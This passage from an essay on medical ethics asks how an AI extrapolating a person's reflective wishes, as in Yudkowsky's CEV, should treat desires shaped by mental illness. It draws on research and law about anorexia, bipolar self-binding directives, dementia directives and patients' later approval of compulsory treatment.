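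Later interviews by the same group are more encouraging for extrapolation. Hope, Tan and colleagues (2013), in *Agency, ambivalence and authenticity*, spoke to patients aged 15 to 26 and found serious inner conflict, with unstable preferences and beliefs. *The ability to value* likewise notes that many patients prize thinness and also don't want to die. Patients like Lucy may therefore be rarer than her prominence in the philosophical literature suggests. If Hanna is conflicted in the same way, an AI could start from her current mind and find something in it that opposes the illness. The result would be hard to predict, but the AI wouldn't have to bring in a value from outside.

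More time to think might even turn a Hanna into a Lucy. Gough (2025), in *Affect, Autonomy, Authenticity, and the Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity*, describes how a desire to lose weight can begin as an ordinary choice before any illness and then get out of control. When another belief or desire conflicts with it, the patient revises the other one. Some patients, when made to face the fact that they can't both live and keep losing weight, give up the desire to live. Gough calls this the problem of tyrannical coherence. A simulated Hanna with fifty years to reflect might first drop her hope of becoming a nurse, then her wish to see her sister grow up, and end up more consistent than she began, in which case Smith's demand for coherence would favour the illness.

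Gough's remedy is to count a person's decision as autonomous only if she can resist the influence of any given emotion, desire or value on it. Judges already say something similar. In a case that *Anorexia, Capacity, and Best Interests* discusses, the court described a woman's need to keep calories out of her body as "the card that trumps all others". *Problems of Control* finds the same concern with impaired control throughout the English cases on anorexia.

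An AI could look for this kind of impairment without judging thinness, by simulating Hanna's decision under many conditions and checking whether she could ever act against the desire. But a mother who could never bring herself to abandon her child might fail the same check. The check is neutral only if we can explain why her love isn't tyrannical without saying that it is good to have. And even if the AI found that Hanna can't resist her desire, it still wouldn't know what she would choose if she could.

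Depression shows that the answer depends on what an illness has damaged. *Autonomy and Depression* (Radoilska, 2011) describes people who still think their work or friendships worthwhile but no longer feel moved to pursue them. The AI can start from these people's minds as they are, because they have lost only their motivation, not their values. Other depressed people judge that their lives aren't worth living. A person may still endorse this judgement on reflection even though she already knows the fact that was supposed to change her mind, that others would call it a symptom.

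Radoilska objects to requiring that autonomous choices be compatible with self-respect, a rule that would exclude many refusals that come from depression. She argues that autonomy alone could then no longer protect a choice, because we would first have to decide that the choice was worthwhile. Her own solution tries to remain neutral by locating the fault in the depressed person's relation to her motives. If it works, it shows that the patient's refusal doesn't deserve the usual protection, but the AI would still have to work out what the patient wants instead.

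### Removing the illness first

Removing the illness first would break Yudkowsky's rule that extrapolation starts from the person's present mind. He used a made-up word to show that starting from an improved mind is circular: "You cannot ask what definition of flongy you would choose if you were flongier."

"Healthy" is like "flongy" here. If the AI wants to know what Hanna would count as a healthy attitude to food, it can't start by giving her that attitude. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about emotions. Someone who proposes to extrapolate people's compassion but not their hatred has already judged that compassion is good and hatred bad. Yudkowsky would rather have the AI extrapolate that judgement along with everything else in the mind that made it.

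CEV can exclude some desires. It includes the phrase "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", which requires the AI to check whether Fred wants a desire to count before it works out what his wishes add up to. This is probably the most promising way out of the dilemma, because the patient decides what belongs to the illness. It could work for many patients, such as someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder who hates her urge to wash. She could tell the AI to ignore the urge, and the AI would not need a theory of health to do so. But Hanna would tell the AI to keep her desire to be thin, so this method would not exclude it.

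Medicine and law can't do this for the AI either, although many of their practitioners think they know where the illness stops. *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa* reports that 72 per cent of the psychiatrists who responded to a survey agreed that treatment refusal comes from the anorexia and doesn't fully reflect the patient's true wishes. In *Competency to Refuse Psychotropic Medication*, the legal scholar Saks (1993) examines and rejects two standards that would turn this view into law. Under one, a patient is incompetent if illness has changed her so much that she is like a different person. Under the other, she is incompetent if her choice is a product of mental illness. The standard Saks defends requires only that the patient understand what she has been told and have no patently false beliefs about her condition and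 the treatment. Under it, a patient may refuse medication because she thinks she is bad and deserves to suffer, and Hanna would very likely be found competent.

Tan's colleague Tony Hope was among those who disagreed, holding that a value is inauthentic if a psychiatric disorder caused it. He told Gough that he proposed this as a last resort, because there seemed to be no way to explain what was wrong with such values without circular reasoning. The proposal also fails to cover some of the patients it was meant for because, as Gough points out, the wish to lose weight may predate the disorder.

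Doctors who try to apply the idea disagree. Takimoto (2022), in *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, gave the same case description to 53 physicians in Japan, 85 in Britain and 85 in the United States. In each country, between 23 and 35 per cent thought patients with anorexia lack the capacity to decide. These physicians put significantly more weight than the others on how pathological the patient's values were. An AI trained on doctors' assessments would learn both opinions and have no basis for choosing between them.

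Instead of removing a value, the AI could try to correct a fault of reasoning, for instance by requiring simulated Hanna to care about her future as much as her present. Psychologists often treat this as a rule of rationality, whereas economists, by Craigie's account, tend to treat concern for the future as a preference that a person may or may not have. Philosophers also disagree. Thomas Nagel held that someone who ignores her future is cut off from herself as a being who lasts through time, while Derek Parfit thought that concern for a future self could rationally weaken as the psychological ties to that self weaken. Craigie concludes that concern for the future matters in psychiatric cases but is hard to reconcile with neutrality. Giving future years full weight may not help with Hanna anyway, since her ranking won't change if she expects to care about thinness just as much in ten years.

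### Advisers who were never ill

Critics of ideal-adviser theories have found much the same problem even when the person is healthy. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel asked how an adviser could learn what all of a person's possible lives would be like. Written reports wouldn't be enough, because some things can be understood only by experiencing them. If the adviser lived the lives one after another, her memories of the earlier ones would distort the later ones. For example, she couldn't experience a sheltered life as its owner does while remembering a hundred others. She could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but it isn't clear that the resulting mind would judge well or still be hers.

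Rosati made a related point in her 1995 paper: what a person can appreciate depends on her character, and no single character can appreciate everything. Hanna's adviser would have to lose her fear of an ordinary dinner to know what it is like for someone unafraid of it, but she can't know what thinness means to Hanna unless she keeps that fear. Rosati also doubted that the wishes of a person so altered would have any authority over the original. In Sobel's grimmer version of this worry, a vastly improved Hanna might see the actual Hanna's life as many people see life after a severe brain injury, and find little point in its continuing.

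Brandt wanted the facts brought vividly to mind. Velleman objects that the same fact can be presented as a sentence, a diagram or a picture, and each may move a person differently. Hanna might shrug at a mortality table but weep at a letter from her sister. An AI that can choose the form can to some extent choose the result without telling her anything false.

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks why anyone should improve the judge at all. We consult a working watch because there is a correct time and the watch is likely to show it. Someone who thinks Hanna's good is independent of her wishes can justify idealising her in the same way, since clearer thinking would help her discover it. But on theories like Brandt's, her good depends on what she would want, so there is no independent correct answer for reflection to help her find, and the improvements look arbitrary.

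Sobel's 2009 paper on idealisation may contain the best reply. He gives information a special role because a person's attitude should be to the option as it really is. The woman who longs to marry her sweetheart wants the marriage she imagines, and correct information lets her respond to the one she would get. This justifies adding facts, but it gives no reason to remove a desire that remains when Hanna sees clearly what she is choosing. An AI that followed this reply would therefore still have to rely on what the ill mind wants.

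In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson argue that Yudkowsky's proposal may escape such objections. CEV is a method for finding out what to do, not a theory of what a person's good consists in, and such a method can be useful without being perfect. It also doesn't need one mind that has lived every life. Borrowing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament, they suggest that many versions of a person could take part, each speaking from her own experience.

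This answers Sobel's point about memory rather well. For Hanna, though, the result would depend on who got the seats. A parliament mostly of women who had recovered would vote to remove the desire, while one of women who had remained ill might vote to keep it. The AI could allot seats by how likely each future is, but those likelihoods depend on whether anyone treats her, which is what the parliament is supposed to decide.

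Joe Carlsmith, in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), argues that there are many procedures for idealising a person, that they may give different answers, and that her present attitudes may not single out the right one. At some point she may have to choose what to value instead of discovering what she already values. A defender of extrapolation can accept much of this and ask the AI to act only where all reasonable procedures agree. That rule is sensible and would be enough for many decisions, but Hanna's case doesn't meet it, because procedures that keep her desire and procedures that remove it would give different answers to the question her doctors are asking.

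### Illness and difference

If someone has to decide what counts as illness, it matters how well people have done so in the past. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual listed homosexuality as a mental disorder until December 1973, when the association's trustees voted to remove it. Members upheld the decision in a 1974 referendum. Robert Spitzer, the psychiatrist who drafted the change, argued that a condition should count as a disorder only if it regularly caused distress or impaired social functioning. Many gay people were content and functioned well. The association kept a diagnosis for people troubled by their orientation, and a version of it remained in the manual until 1987.

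If an AI had extrapolated the wishes of a gay man in 1965 by first removing every illness in the manual, it would have made him heterosexual before working out what he wanted. Starting from his existing mind might have been better, because he could have learned that much of his misery came from how other people treated him. But he might have sincerely wished to be heterosexual, and an AI that made him more like the person he wished to be would then have changed his orientation too. Removing the illness first would have wronged this man, and starting from the patient's own mind seems to fail Lucy, so neither policy is safe for everyone.

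People still disagree about whether autism should be treated. Some autistic people regard it as a way of being human that others should accommodate. Jim Sinclair, an autistic activist, told parents in 1993 that autism can't be separated from the person, so wishing it away means wishing for a different child. Other autistic people want treatment, as do some parents of children who can't speak or who injure themselves. Part of the disagreement arises because the diagnosis covers such different people. An AI could avoid that part by asking about particular difficulties, such as seizures or a painful sensitivity to noise, but it would still have to decide whether little interest in company is a difficulty. Yudkowsky also mentions autistic people when he asks whether a majority should rescue infants who might not want it, and a majority with that power in 1965 would probably have "rescued" the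 gay man from being gay.

Psychiatric manuals include a safeguard against this. Freyenhagen and O'Shea note that both the American manual of the time and its international counterpart said that conflict with society is not a disorder unless it is a symptom of dysfunction, presumably in part because Soviet psychiatrists had diagnosed dissidents as ill. But the manuals measured dysfunction partly by how well a person managed at work and in society, and dissidents often can't manage well in either. Their criteria for particular disorders also often use words such as "undue", "excessive" and "unreasonable", and patients with some of these disorders see nothing excessive in what they do.

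In *The Concept of Mental Disorder* (1992), Jerome Wakefield drew a firmer line by defining a disorder as a harmful dysfunction. A dysfunction exists when some mechanism in the mind or body fails to do what natural selection designed it to do, as when a heart fails to pump blood. Whether a dysfunction exists is meant to be a question of biological fact. It is harmful if it deprives the person of some benefit, judged by the standards of her culture. On this account, neither disapproval alone nor a harmless dysfunction is enough to make someone ill.

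If Hanna's AI used this definition, it would first have to find the mechanism that had failed. That might be whatever regulates hunger, perceives the body or learns what to fear, but nobody knows enough about how these evolved to be confident what each was for. Knowing more might even lead the AI to the wrong answer. Suppose indifference to food once helped starving people keep walking until they reached better land. Hanna's mechanism might then be doing what it evolved to do, and by this definition she would have no disorder, even though she was dying from its effects.

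The harm condition brings back the judgement that neutrality was supposed to avoid. People in Hanna's culture would call her state harmful, but she wouldn't. People in the gay man's culture in 1965 would have called his state harmful too, so only the biology could have kept him from being classed as ill, and biologists still dispute why homosexuality exists. He would have had little reason to trust a definition that made his status depend on the outcome of that research.

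Even if the AI could clearly establish that someone had a disorder, it would still not know what to put in its place. Using Wakefield's definition, it might identify a fault in how Hanna learned to be afraid. But with that fault repaired, she might stop caring about her weight, or she might care about it as many dancers do and still eat enough. A value can also be worth keeping even if a disorder gave rise to it. A woman first drawn to medicine by an obsessive fear of germs may love the work long after the fear has gone, and an AI that removed everything her illness had caused would remove that love too.

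The definition is more useful for stopping an AI than for directing it. Without evidence of a failed mechanism, the AI should not treat a desire as illness, and that rule would at least have put the burden of proof on those who wanted to change the gay man. For cases the definition doesn't settle, Freyenhagen and O'Shea recommend being open about the values in any standard of capacity and letting the public contest them. An AI could do something similar for a single patient by running the extrapolation several times and reporting what it removed each time. It might first remove things Hanna doesn't defend, such as her panic at meals and the poor concentration that comes with starvation. If she then chose to eat, her doctors could reasonably say they had learned something about her, but if she did so only after the AI had also removed her attachment to thinness, they would have learned what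 a woman without that attachment wants.

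## Can the person's wishes before treatment decide the matter?

If an AI can't predict what Hanna would want on reflection without first deciding what is healthy, it could instead go by what she has said. But she may have expressed conflicting wishes before treatment. Suppose that at 19 she recovered for ten months, ate ordinary meals and started a nursing course. She told her sister then that if the illness came back, doctors should feed her even if she objected. Now, at 22 and ill again, she says that she was naive at 19 and that nobody should touch her.

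### Wishes expressed during the illness

Doctors ordinarily go by what a patient wants today, and there are good reasons to do so at first with Hanna. She would undergo the treatment and live with the result. She also knows what gaining weight is like for her, which she may have begun to forget during her ten months of recovery. Rehbock (2013), in *How to Respect the Will of Mentally Ill Persons*, adds that a person whose mental abilities decline has no less right to have her will respected. Doctors may have to work harder to find out what she wants, and occasionally they may have to intervene, but a choice that seems irrational to them may make sense from the patient's position.

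Some patients still stand by these wishes when they are well. In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) surveyed British people with bipolar disorder, who typically have periods of better health between episodes of mania and depression. One respondent didn't want hospital treatment for mania, and said they were happy and productive while manic, made progress in life that would be impossible in hospital, and did far more damage when severely depressed.

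Other respondents distrusted everything they wanted during an episode. One described becoming suicidal in each episode, being convinced every time that these were "my true desires", and often feeling extraordinarily grateful afterwards to be alive. Someone who has been through this several times is a better witness than an outsider, and this account suggests that feeling sure of a desire is poor evidence that it is what a person really wants. Hanna could refuse just as firmly and pass the usual tests of capacity, as Lucy might, and her refusal could still come from the illness.

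Doctors can take this suspicion too far. Appel (2022), in *Trial by Triad*, discusses American patients with a poor prognosis or a low quality of life who have lost the capacity to decide about treatment. Doctors increasingly follow the wishes such a patient had before losing capacity. If she lost capacity through depression, however, they generally don't, and they may force life-preserving treatment on her even though she previously opposed it. They discount her earlier wish because of her depression, although the depression didn't produce it. Appel would let the previous wishes count for some of these patients.

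### Wishes expressed while well

Someone who expects to fall ill again can try to settle the conflict in advance. In a self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, she instructs clinicians to treat her during a later episode even if she refuses at the time. The second name comes from the hero who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. Potthoff, Finke and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, describe such a directive as advance consent to involuntary admission and treatment. This is unusual, since a patient who consents to surgery can normally change her mind before the operation.

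She writes the directive while she is well, ideally with a clinician who knows her. She might describe the signs that an episode has begun, such as three nights with almost no sleep followed by a spending spree, and state which hospital and drugs she wants and how long staff may keep her. Somebody should confirm that she has capacity when she signs, because otherwise the directive could be doubted for the same reason as the refusal it is supposed to overrule. King's College London's *A systematic review of the reasons behind self binding directives* calls for pilot projects that include a capacity assessment, help with drafting, independent review and secure storage that staff can access during a crisis.

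Deciding when the directive should take effect is harder. Under one model, it takes effect when a clinician judges that the patient has lost the capacity to decide about treatment. Other models rely on the risk of harm, or allow clinicians to enforce the directive whether or not she has capacity. In the Netherlands, where the law has provided for these directives since 2008, a judge has to authorise the treatment. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities wants the person herself to write into the directive when it starts and stops applying, and rejects any test of mental capacity for this purpose.

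A capacity test protects a patient from clinicians who would overrule her too early, but in mania much of the harm may happen before she fails it. By the time a clinician is sure that she can't weigh the decision, she may have spent her savings. Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, explain why some people still want a directive. These people know that mania will almost certainly do enormous damage, and they prefer to let people they trust enforce treatment, even though it will be traumatic.

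The survey by Gergel and colleagues gives the best idea of how common this preference is. In 2017, the charity Bipolar UK emailed a questionnaire to 20,134 people on its mailing list, and 932 people who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder completed it. Of these, 77 per cent thought self-binding was a good idea, 13 per cent were undecided and 10 per cent were against it. The researchers analysed the reasons given by 565 respondents, 82 per cent of whom were in favour. Of those in favour, 89 per cent wrote that their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell, while only 13 per cent mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment in time.

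Of the 65 opponents who gave reasons, about half raised practical problems, including the risk that they would change their minds and forget to update the document. Forty per cent said their thinking during an episode was still valid, and the same share thought self-binding would damage their rights, autonomy or self-respect.

The survey probably overstates support. Its response rate was 5.61 per cent, and most of those who gave reasons were white British women. The question began "Some people think a 'self-binding statement' is a good idea", which may have encouraged agreement. It then asked whether an advance care plan should stand even if the person no longer agreed with it, but did not mention detention or forced medication.

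On the other hand, many supporters had experienced compulsion themselves. Of the supporters who gave reasons, 36 per cent had been detained under mental health law, compared with 25 per cent of the opponents. *Why have I not been told about this?*, an earlier analysis of the same survey, also found more interest in self-binding among people who had experienced compulsory treatment, and among those who trusted mental health services. In that analysis, 88 per cent of respondents wanted to plan their care in advance, but 64 per cent hadn't.

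Most of Gergel and colleagues' respondents described becoming ill as a definite shift into impaired thinking, and only 12 worried that a directive might take effect while they could still decide. The researchers think this answers a fear that has held directives back. It may answer it only in part, because clinicians may be unable to spot a shift that patients are confident is clear. One undecided respondent had sometimes been unwell and still perfectly able to make decisions.

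There is much less evidence about what happens when clinicians enforce a directive. In *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice*, Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues (2023) reviewed 50 articles to collect reasons for and against directives, but did not measure results. The nearest evidence comes from American psychiatric advance directives, which can refuse treatment as well as request it. According to *Protecting the Autonomy of Patients with Severe Mental Illness* (2023), between 4 and 13 per cent of psychiatric patients surveyed at several sites had completed one, although 66 to 77 per cent said they would like to if they had help. The article reports that help from people who have been mentally ill themselves leads to fewer compulsory admissions. It also cites a report from North Carolina that clinicians there routinely override directives by committing the patient to hospital.

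Hanna never wrote down what she told her sister, but it has much of the force of a self-binding directive. It gives her doctors a reason to feed her that doesn't depend on guessing what she would want on reflection. It doesn't clearly allow the AI to remove her desire to be thin, because at 19 she asked to be fed and may never have imagined anything else. If a future patient explicitly asked for such a change and understood what she was asking for, her request would be better evidence than a prediction of what she would want.

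### A patient who chose mania

A self-binding directive lets a person decide, while healthier, how they should be treated when they are less well. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutch man for whom this had an uncomfortable result. He had advanced Parkinson's disease and had been receiving deep brain stimulation for three years. With the stimulation on, he could move acceptably well, but he was manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser didn't help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his judgement came back, but his movement symptoms became so severe that he was bedridden. They found no setting that avoided both problems.

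He could live in a nursing home without stimulation, disabled but mentally well, or on a psychiatric ward with it, mobile but manic. When the stimulation was off, his doctors considered him competent to decide. In that condition he chose the stimulation, and he went to a long-stay psychiatric ward under a legal commitment he had agreed to.

The doctors had good reason to ask the man while he was unstimulated because he could compare the two lives, not because his brain was free of stimulation. Meier and D'Sa (2025) illustrate this in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* with an invented patient, Margaret, who has seizures and struggles to retain and weigh information when her stimulator is off. Her doctors should ask her with it on. So Hanna's refusal doesn't gain authority merely because she made it before anyone altered her brain.

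The Dutch patient's choice is also evidence against a natural assumption about extrapolated preferences, that a person who thinks clearly will want to go on thinking clearly. He gave up clear thinking so that he could move. An AI that had predicted his wishes from a general theory of what rational people value might well have left him bedridden.

It is less certain how freely he chose, since he had to decide while his symptoms were at their worst. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* discusses another suggestion from the philosopher Felicitas Kraemer, that he may have felt more like himself when stimulated. The paper calls this speculative because it rests on her interpretation and not on anything he said. Other patients may be able to avoid the dilemma. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, a systematic review, reports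 that doctors can relieve stimulation-induced mania by reducing the current or moving it to a different contact on the electrode.

Sometimes a patient has capacity both with and without treatment but wants different things in each state. Meier and D'Sa imagine Ruth, who has bowel cancer and a stimulator that controls her Parkinson's disease but lowers her mood. With the device on, she prefers a simple operation that would make her more comfortable but leave the cancer. With it off, she feels able to face a harder operation that might remove the cancer. Testing her capacity can't settle which decision to follow, because she passes both times.

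They recommend asking such patients twice, once in each state. If the answers agree, the doctors can regard the decision as unaffected by the stimulation. But the illness may still affect it. Hanna might refuse to gain weight whether a stimulator was on or off, because neither setting relieved her anorexia.

Asking a person both before and after treatment also requires that the treatment be reversible. When a clinician switches off a brain stimulator, most of its effects on the mind fade within hours, although some changes to the tissue remain. Drugs can take weeks to leave the body, and surgery that destroys brain tissue is permanent. The AI would permanently remove Hanna's desire, so her doctors could ask her before and after, but they could not restore the desire and ask her to consider her later answer.

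### When the earlier self won't return

A person with bipolar disorder usually gets better, and can then approve of the treatment she received or revoke the directive she wrote. Someone who writes a directive about her own dementia will never be able to do either once it takes effect, and philosophers disagree about whether it should bind her carers.

The standard example is Margo, a woman with advanced dementia. Andrew Firlik, a medical student who visited her, called her "one of the happiest people I have known". In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asks us to suppose that Margo, while competent, had signed a directive refusing anything beyond palliative care if she developed dementia. *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients* (Bae, 2018) discusses a version in which Margo then catches pneumonia, will die without treatment, and says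 she wants to live.

Dworkin would follow the directive. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as the pleasure of a round of golf, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life as a whole worthwhile. Margo made her decision when she could still judge her life as a whole, and he thinks she can't revise it now because she has lost that ability. He uses the term "precedent autonomy" for the right to make such decisions for one's later self. In his view, overruling the directive for the sake of Margo's present happiness would be paternalistic toward her earlier, competent self.

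The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replies that healthy people know too little about dementia. They picture it as tragic and degrading, but many people who have it are less miserable than others suppose. A doctor shouldn't accept a refusal from a patient who misunderstands her condition, so Dresser doubts that doctors should follow a directive written in similar ignorance if a contented woman would die as a result. Illness also changes what people care about, and we normally allow people to act on their new values.

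Bae sides with Dworkin but tries to meet part of Dresser's objection by reading the directive as a conditional. Suppose Margo refused treatment because she expected dementia to take away her self-awareness and her ability to plan. On Bae's reading, her carers should check whether it has. If she still has both, then by her own reasoning the directive doesn't apply. If she has lost them, the directive stands even if she is happy, because she didn't refuse treatment out of fear of being unhappy. This approach corrects for Margo's mistakes about what dementia would do to her, but it doesn't help if she has since come to care less about planning and more about enjoying her afternoons. Dresser would let her change her mind in that way, whereas Dworkin thinks she no longer can.

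Something similar happened to Walter Jens, a German professor of rhetoric who had campaigned for legal euthanasia and thought dementia incompatible with human dignity. Rehbock recounts that after he developed dementia himself, he enjoyed things he used to despise, such as living on a farm and playing with animals. His wife, Inge Jens, had shared his opinions, but in 2009 she said, "I know today that my husband does not want to die." Rehbock takes behaviour like his to express a real will, even if the person can no longer argue for it. Inge Jens knew her husband well before and during his illness, which makes her a strong witness, but she would also have had to act on his earlier wish.

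Demuynck (2026), in *Hoe bepaal je of iemand wilsbekwaam is?*, reports that Belgian law requires patients to have capacity both when they request euthanasia and when a doctor carries it out. The rule protects someone like Jens, but it means a person with dementia who is sure of her decision may have to die sooner than she would like, while she still has capacity. A posthumous open letter by Lode Deconinck has revived the debate about whether the law should change for people with dementia.

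Hanna's refusal resembles Margo's directive, since she is trying to prevent a future in which she would be contented but would have lost what she now values most. If she is competent, Dworkin's argument supports respecting her refusal, because she has organised her life around being thin. Dresser's argument seems to support the treatment, since Hanna may know little about living without that value. But Dresser is defending a woman who has already changed and needs medicine to survive. The Hanna who no longer cares about thinness doesn't exist yet, so her interests can't be a reason to bring her about. Dresser's argument would be a good reason not to reverse the treatment once Hanna was happy with it, but whether to start it is a separate question.

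### Will and preferences

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, requires states to respect a person's "rights, will and preferences" when they support or limit her legal decisions. It doesn't explain how "will" differs from "preferences", or which should prevail if they conflict.

The committee that monitors the convention wants to abolish involuntary treatment. Gergel and colleagues point out that the committee also supports a right to plan ahead, which is hard to reconcile with abolition because some people plan ahead by asking for involuntary treatment. When carers can't find out what someone wants, the committee tells them to act on the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences rather than on what they think is best for her.

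The psychiatrist George Szmukler distinguishes a person's will from her preferences. Her will consists of her deeply held and fairly stable values and commitments, including her idea of a good life. Her preferences are what she wants at the moment. Normally the two agree. When they don't, Szmukler generally gives priority to the will, in physical as well as mental illness. Suppose a man who has always hoped to see his grandchildren grow up pulls out his drip while delirious. Leaving it out would satisfy his preference but defeat his will, so a nurse who puts it back respects what he wants in the more important sense.

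Rehbock similarly distinguishes a person's real will from what the person says they want. She warns carers to be very careful in claiming to know the real will. If carers can't argue the matter out with the person, she says, they must be very certain that the person would consent.

This reading resembles extrapolation, because both are based on a person's deeper commitments rather than just her request. But Szmukler's version relies on commitments she has already shown, whereas Yudkowsky's AI would also consider how she might change if she learned more and matured further. Szmukler's version is easier to check, because Hanna's sister can say what Hanna cared about at 19, but nobody knows what she would care about after fifty years of reflection.

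Szmukler's distinction can favour the illness, like the test of enduring identity that Lucy passed. If Hanna had never recovered at 19, thinness might well be her most stable value, and a sudden longing for pasta would be the passing preference. Her doctors would then have to put thinness first, unless they found an equally deep commitment that opposed it.

### Patients with no healthy period to consult

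Many patients are in this position. Gergel and colleagues chose to study bipolar disorder partly because people with it typically recover between episodes. By contrast, anorexia often begins in the early teens, and some people have been depressed for as long as they can remember. A woman who has been ill since she was 13 has no adult wishes from before the illness, and her doctors can hardly rely on what she wanted at 12.

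She may still have better weeks, when she could say which treatments she would accept in the worse ones. A request she repeats over many months deserves more weight than one she makes on a single good day. She may also have strong wishes that have little to do with the illness, such as to avoid being restrained or to stay near her sister. Her doctors can use these wishes to choose how to treat her, even if the wishes aren't enough to settle whether to treat her at all.

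Her doctors could also try to give her the experience she lacks. If an adjustable brain stimulator relieved her illness, they could ask her what she wanted while she was better, and ask again after the effects had worn off. The second answer would be especially useful, because she would know from experience what she was accepting or refusing. But she would first have to agree to the trial. If she refuses that too, she has no earlier wish from when she was healthy that her doctors could treat as permission.

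Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, suggest that an illness such as anorexia can harm a patient's identity, so a treatment that changed her might do her good. They think the important question is whether she experiences the change as disruptive or liberating. Doctors can reasonably ask this of a patient who chose the treatment, but she can't answer it beforehand, so doctors can't use it to decide whether to treat someone who refuses.

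### America in 1800

Even a wish that someone held through a long period of health should perhaps not bind them forever. Yudkowsky raises this problem when he considers whether anyone, such as a Last Judge, should be able to stop his AI. He asks, "But should the past have a veto over the future?" and imagines Americans in 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Some abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, while other people would be horrified that federal law had imposed abolition on every state. Even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that.

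People in 1800 could have prevented much of the moral progress of the next two centuries if they had held a veto over it. Yudkowsky infers that any good future will contain something that horrifies us, because things will have improved. Hanna may feel the same horror at the thought of becoming a woman who eats dessert and never counts calories. Almost any recovery would make her more like that woman, so her doctors can't use her horror to judge which recoveries would be good for her.

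But the comparison can't show that the later view is better. People in 2000 would probably have approved of their own values whatever they were. If slavery had spread across the whole country, many Americans in 2000 might have thought the abolitionists foolish. We side with the people of 2000 because we have reasons to think slavery wrong, and those reasons were available in 1800. The change also came through two centuries of argument, politics and war, in which people who disagreed could resist. Hanna would have no chance to resist if an AI removed her desire overnight.

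Her doctors could therefore follow her refusal for now, ask her again at intervals, and expect anyone who wants to override it to give a reason other than her predicted change of mind. A directive that someone writes while well also needs a time limit, as the respondents who worried about outdated plans recognised. If Hanna had written down the request she made at 19, it might have lapsed after a year unless she renewed it. Her doctors would find it much harder to set aside a request she had renewed twice while healthy than a remark she made to her sister three years ago.

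## Can the person's approval afterwards decide the matter?

Hanna's doctors might let her judge, once she is better, whether removing her desire to be thin was good for her, instead of trying to settle that beforehand. If she then thanked them, the judgment that it was good for her would be her own rather than theirs. Psychiatrists have defended compulsory treatment in much this way for half a century.

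### The "thank you" theory

In his 1975 book *Mental Health and Law*, the American psychiatrist Alan Stone defended this argument, which he called the Thank You Theory of civil commitment. Civil commitment is the legal procedure for placing someone in a psychiatric hospital against her will. *Parens Patriae Considerations in the Commitment Process* explains that the theory assumes a patient who temporarily can't make life-sustaining choices will later be thankful to the people who made them for her.

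Stone's own test was stricter than its name suggests. The patient had to have a serious illness that doctors could diagnose reliably, and her refusal had to be incompetent. The court would then ask whether a reasonable person who was that ill would give up some freedom in that particular hospital to get the treatment's usual results. A judge can answer this without predicting what the patient herself will say. The test applies to Hanna only if she is incompetent to refuse, and even then it relies on what a reasonable person would want, which is the kind of outsider's standard her doctors hoped to avoid.

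The popular version of the theory uses the patient's own gratitude as the test, instead of a reasonable person's judgment. This seems to respect her more, and researchers can partly check it by asking patients afterwards.

### What patients say after compulsory treatment

Gardner and colleagues (1999), in *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, interviewed 433 psychiatric patients within two days of admission, and interviewed 267 of them again four to eight weeks after they went home. Of these 267, 64 had said on admission that they didn't need to be in hospital. By the second interview, 33 of the 64 (52 per cent) had changed their minds, so a doctor who predicted that such a patient would later agree with the admission would have been right about half the time.

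The real figure could be quite different, because 38 per cent of the original patients had no second interview. If patients who denied needing hospital dropped out at the same rate as everyone else, about 40 of them are missing. The share who changed their minds could then be anywhere from 32 to 70 per cent, depending on what the missing patients thought.

*Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* reports a much larger European study. Researchers in ten countries interviewed 1,353 people three months after an involuntary admission, two-thirds of those they had started with. Of these, 62.6 per cent approved of having been admitted and the rest disapproved. If everyone who was missing had disapproved, the approval rate would have been about 42 per cent. Also, 152 of the people interviewed were still in hospital, where they may have been reluctant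 to criticise the staff.

The European researchers also found lower approval among patients whom staff had medicated by force (57.7 per cent) than among the others (64.6 per cent). The difference remained after they allowed for diagnosis and sex. Seclusion and physical restraint were not clearly linked to approval. Staff don't choose at random whom to medicate by force, so forced medication may not have caused the difference. But of the measures studied, it is the closest to what the AI would do to Hanna, and the only one clearly linked to lower approval.

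Studies of this kind also tend to miss the most severely ill. *Coerced Hospital Admission and Symptom Change* followed patients in 11 European countries, but could recruit only people able to give informed consent to the research. However, its interviewers had no part in the patients' care, which should have made it easier for patients to complain.

The results vary widely between studies. *Coercion in psychiatric care* cites a review by Katsakou, in which between 33 and 81 per cent of patients later regarded their involuntary admission as justified or the treatment as beneficial. Edelsohn and Hiday interviewed people in one American state who had been candidates for commitment, six months after their discharge. Most viewed commitment positively, but a substantial minority viewed it negatively.

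Part of the variation comes from which question patients are asked. A patient can think that she needed to be in hospital, think that the treatment helped, or be glad that someone forced it on her, and only the last resembles a thank-you. *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, a recent study at two South African hospitals, found that at discharge two-thirds of the patients recognised that they had needed hospital treatment, but just over a third were pleased that they had been admitted. Patients with good insight were more often pleased, which is partly true by definition, since psychiatrists count agreeing that one is ill as a sign of insight.

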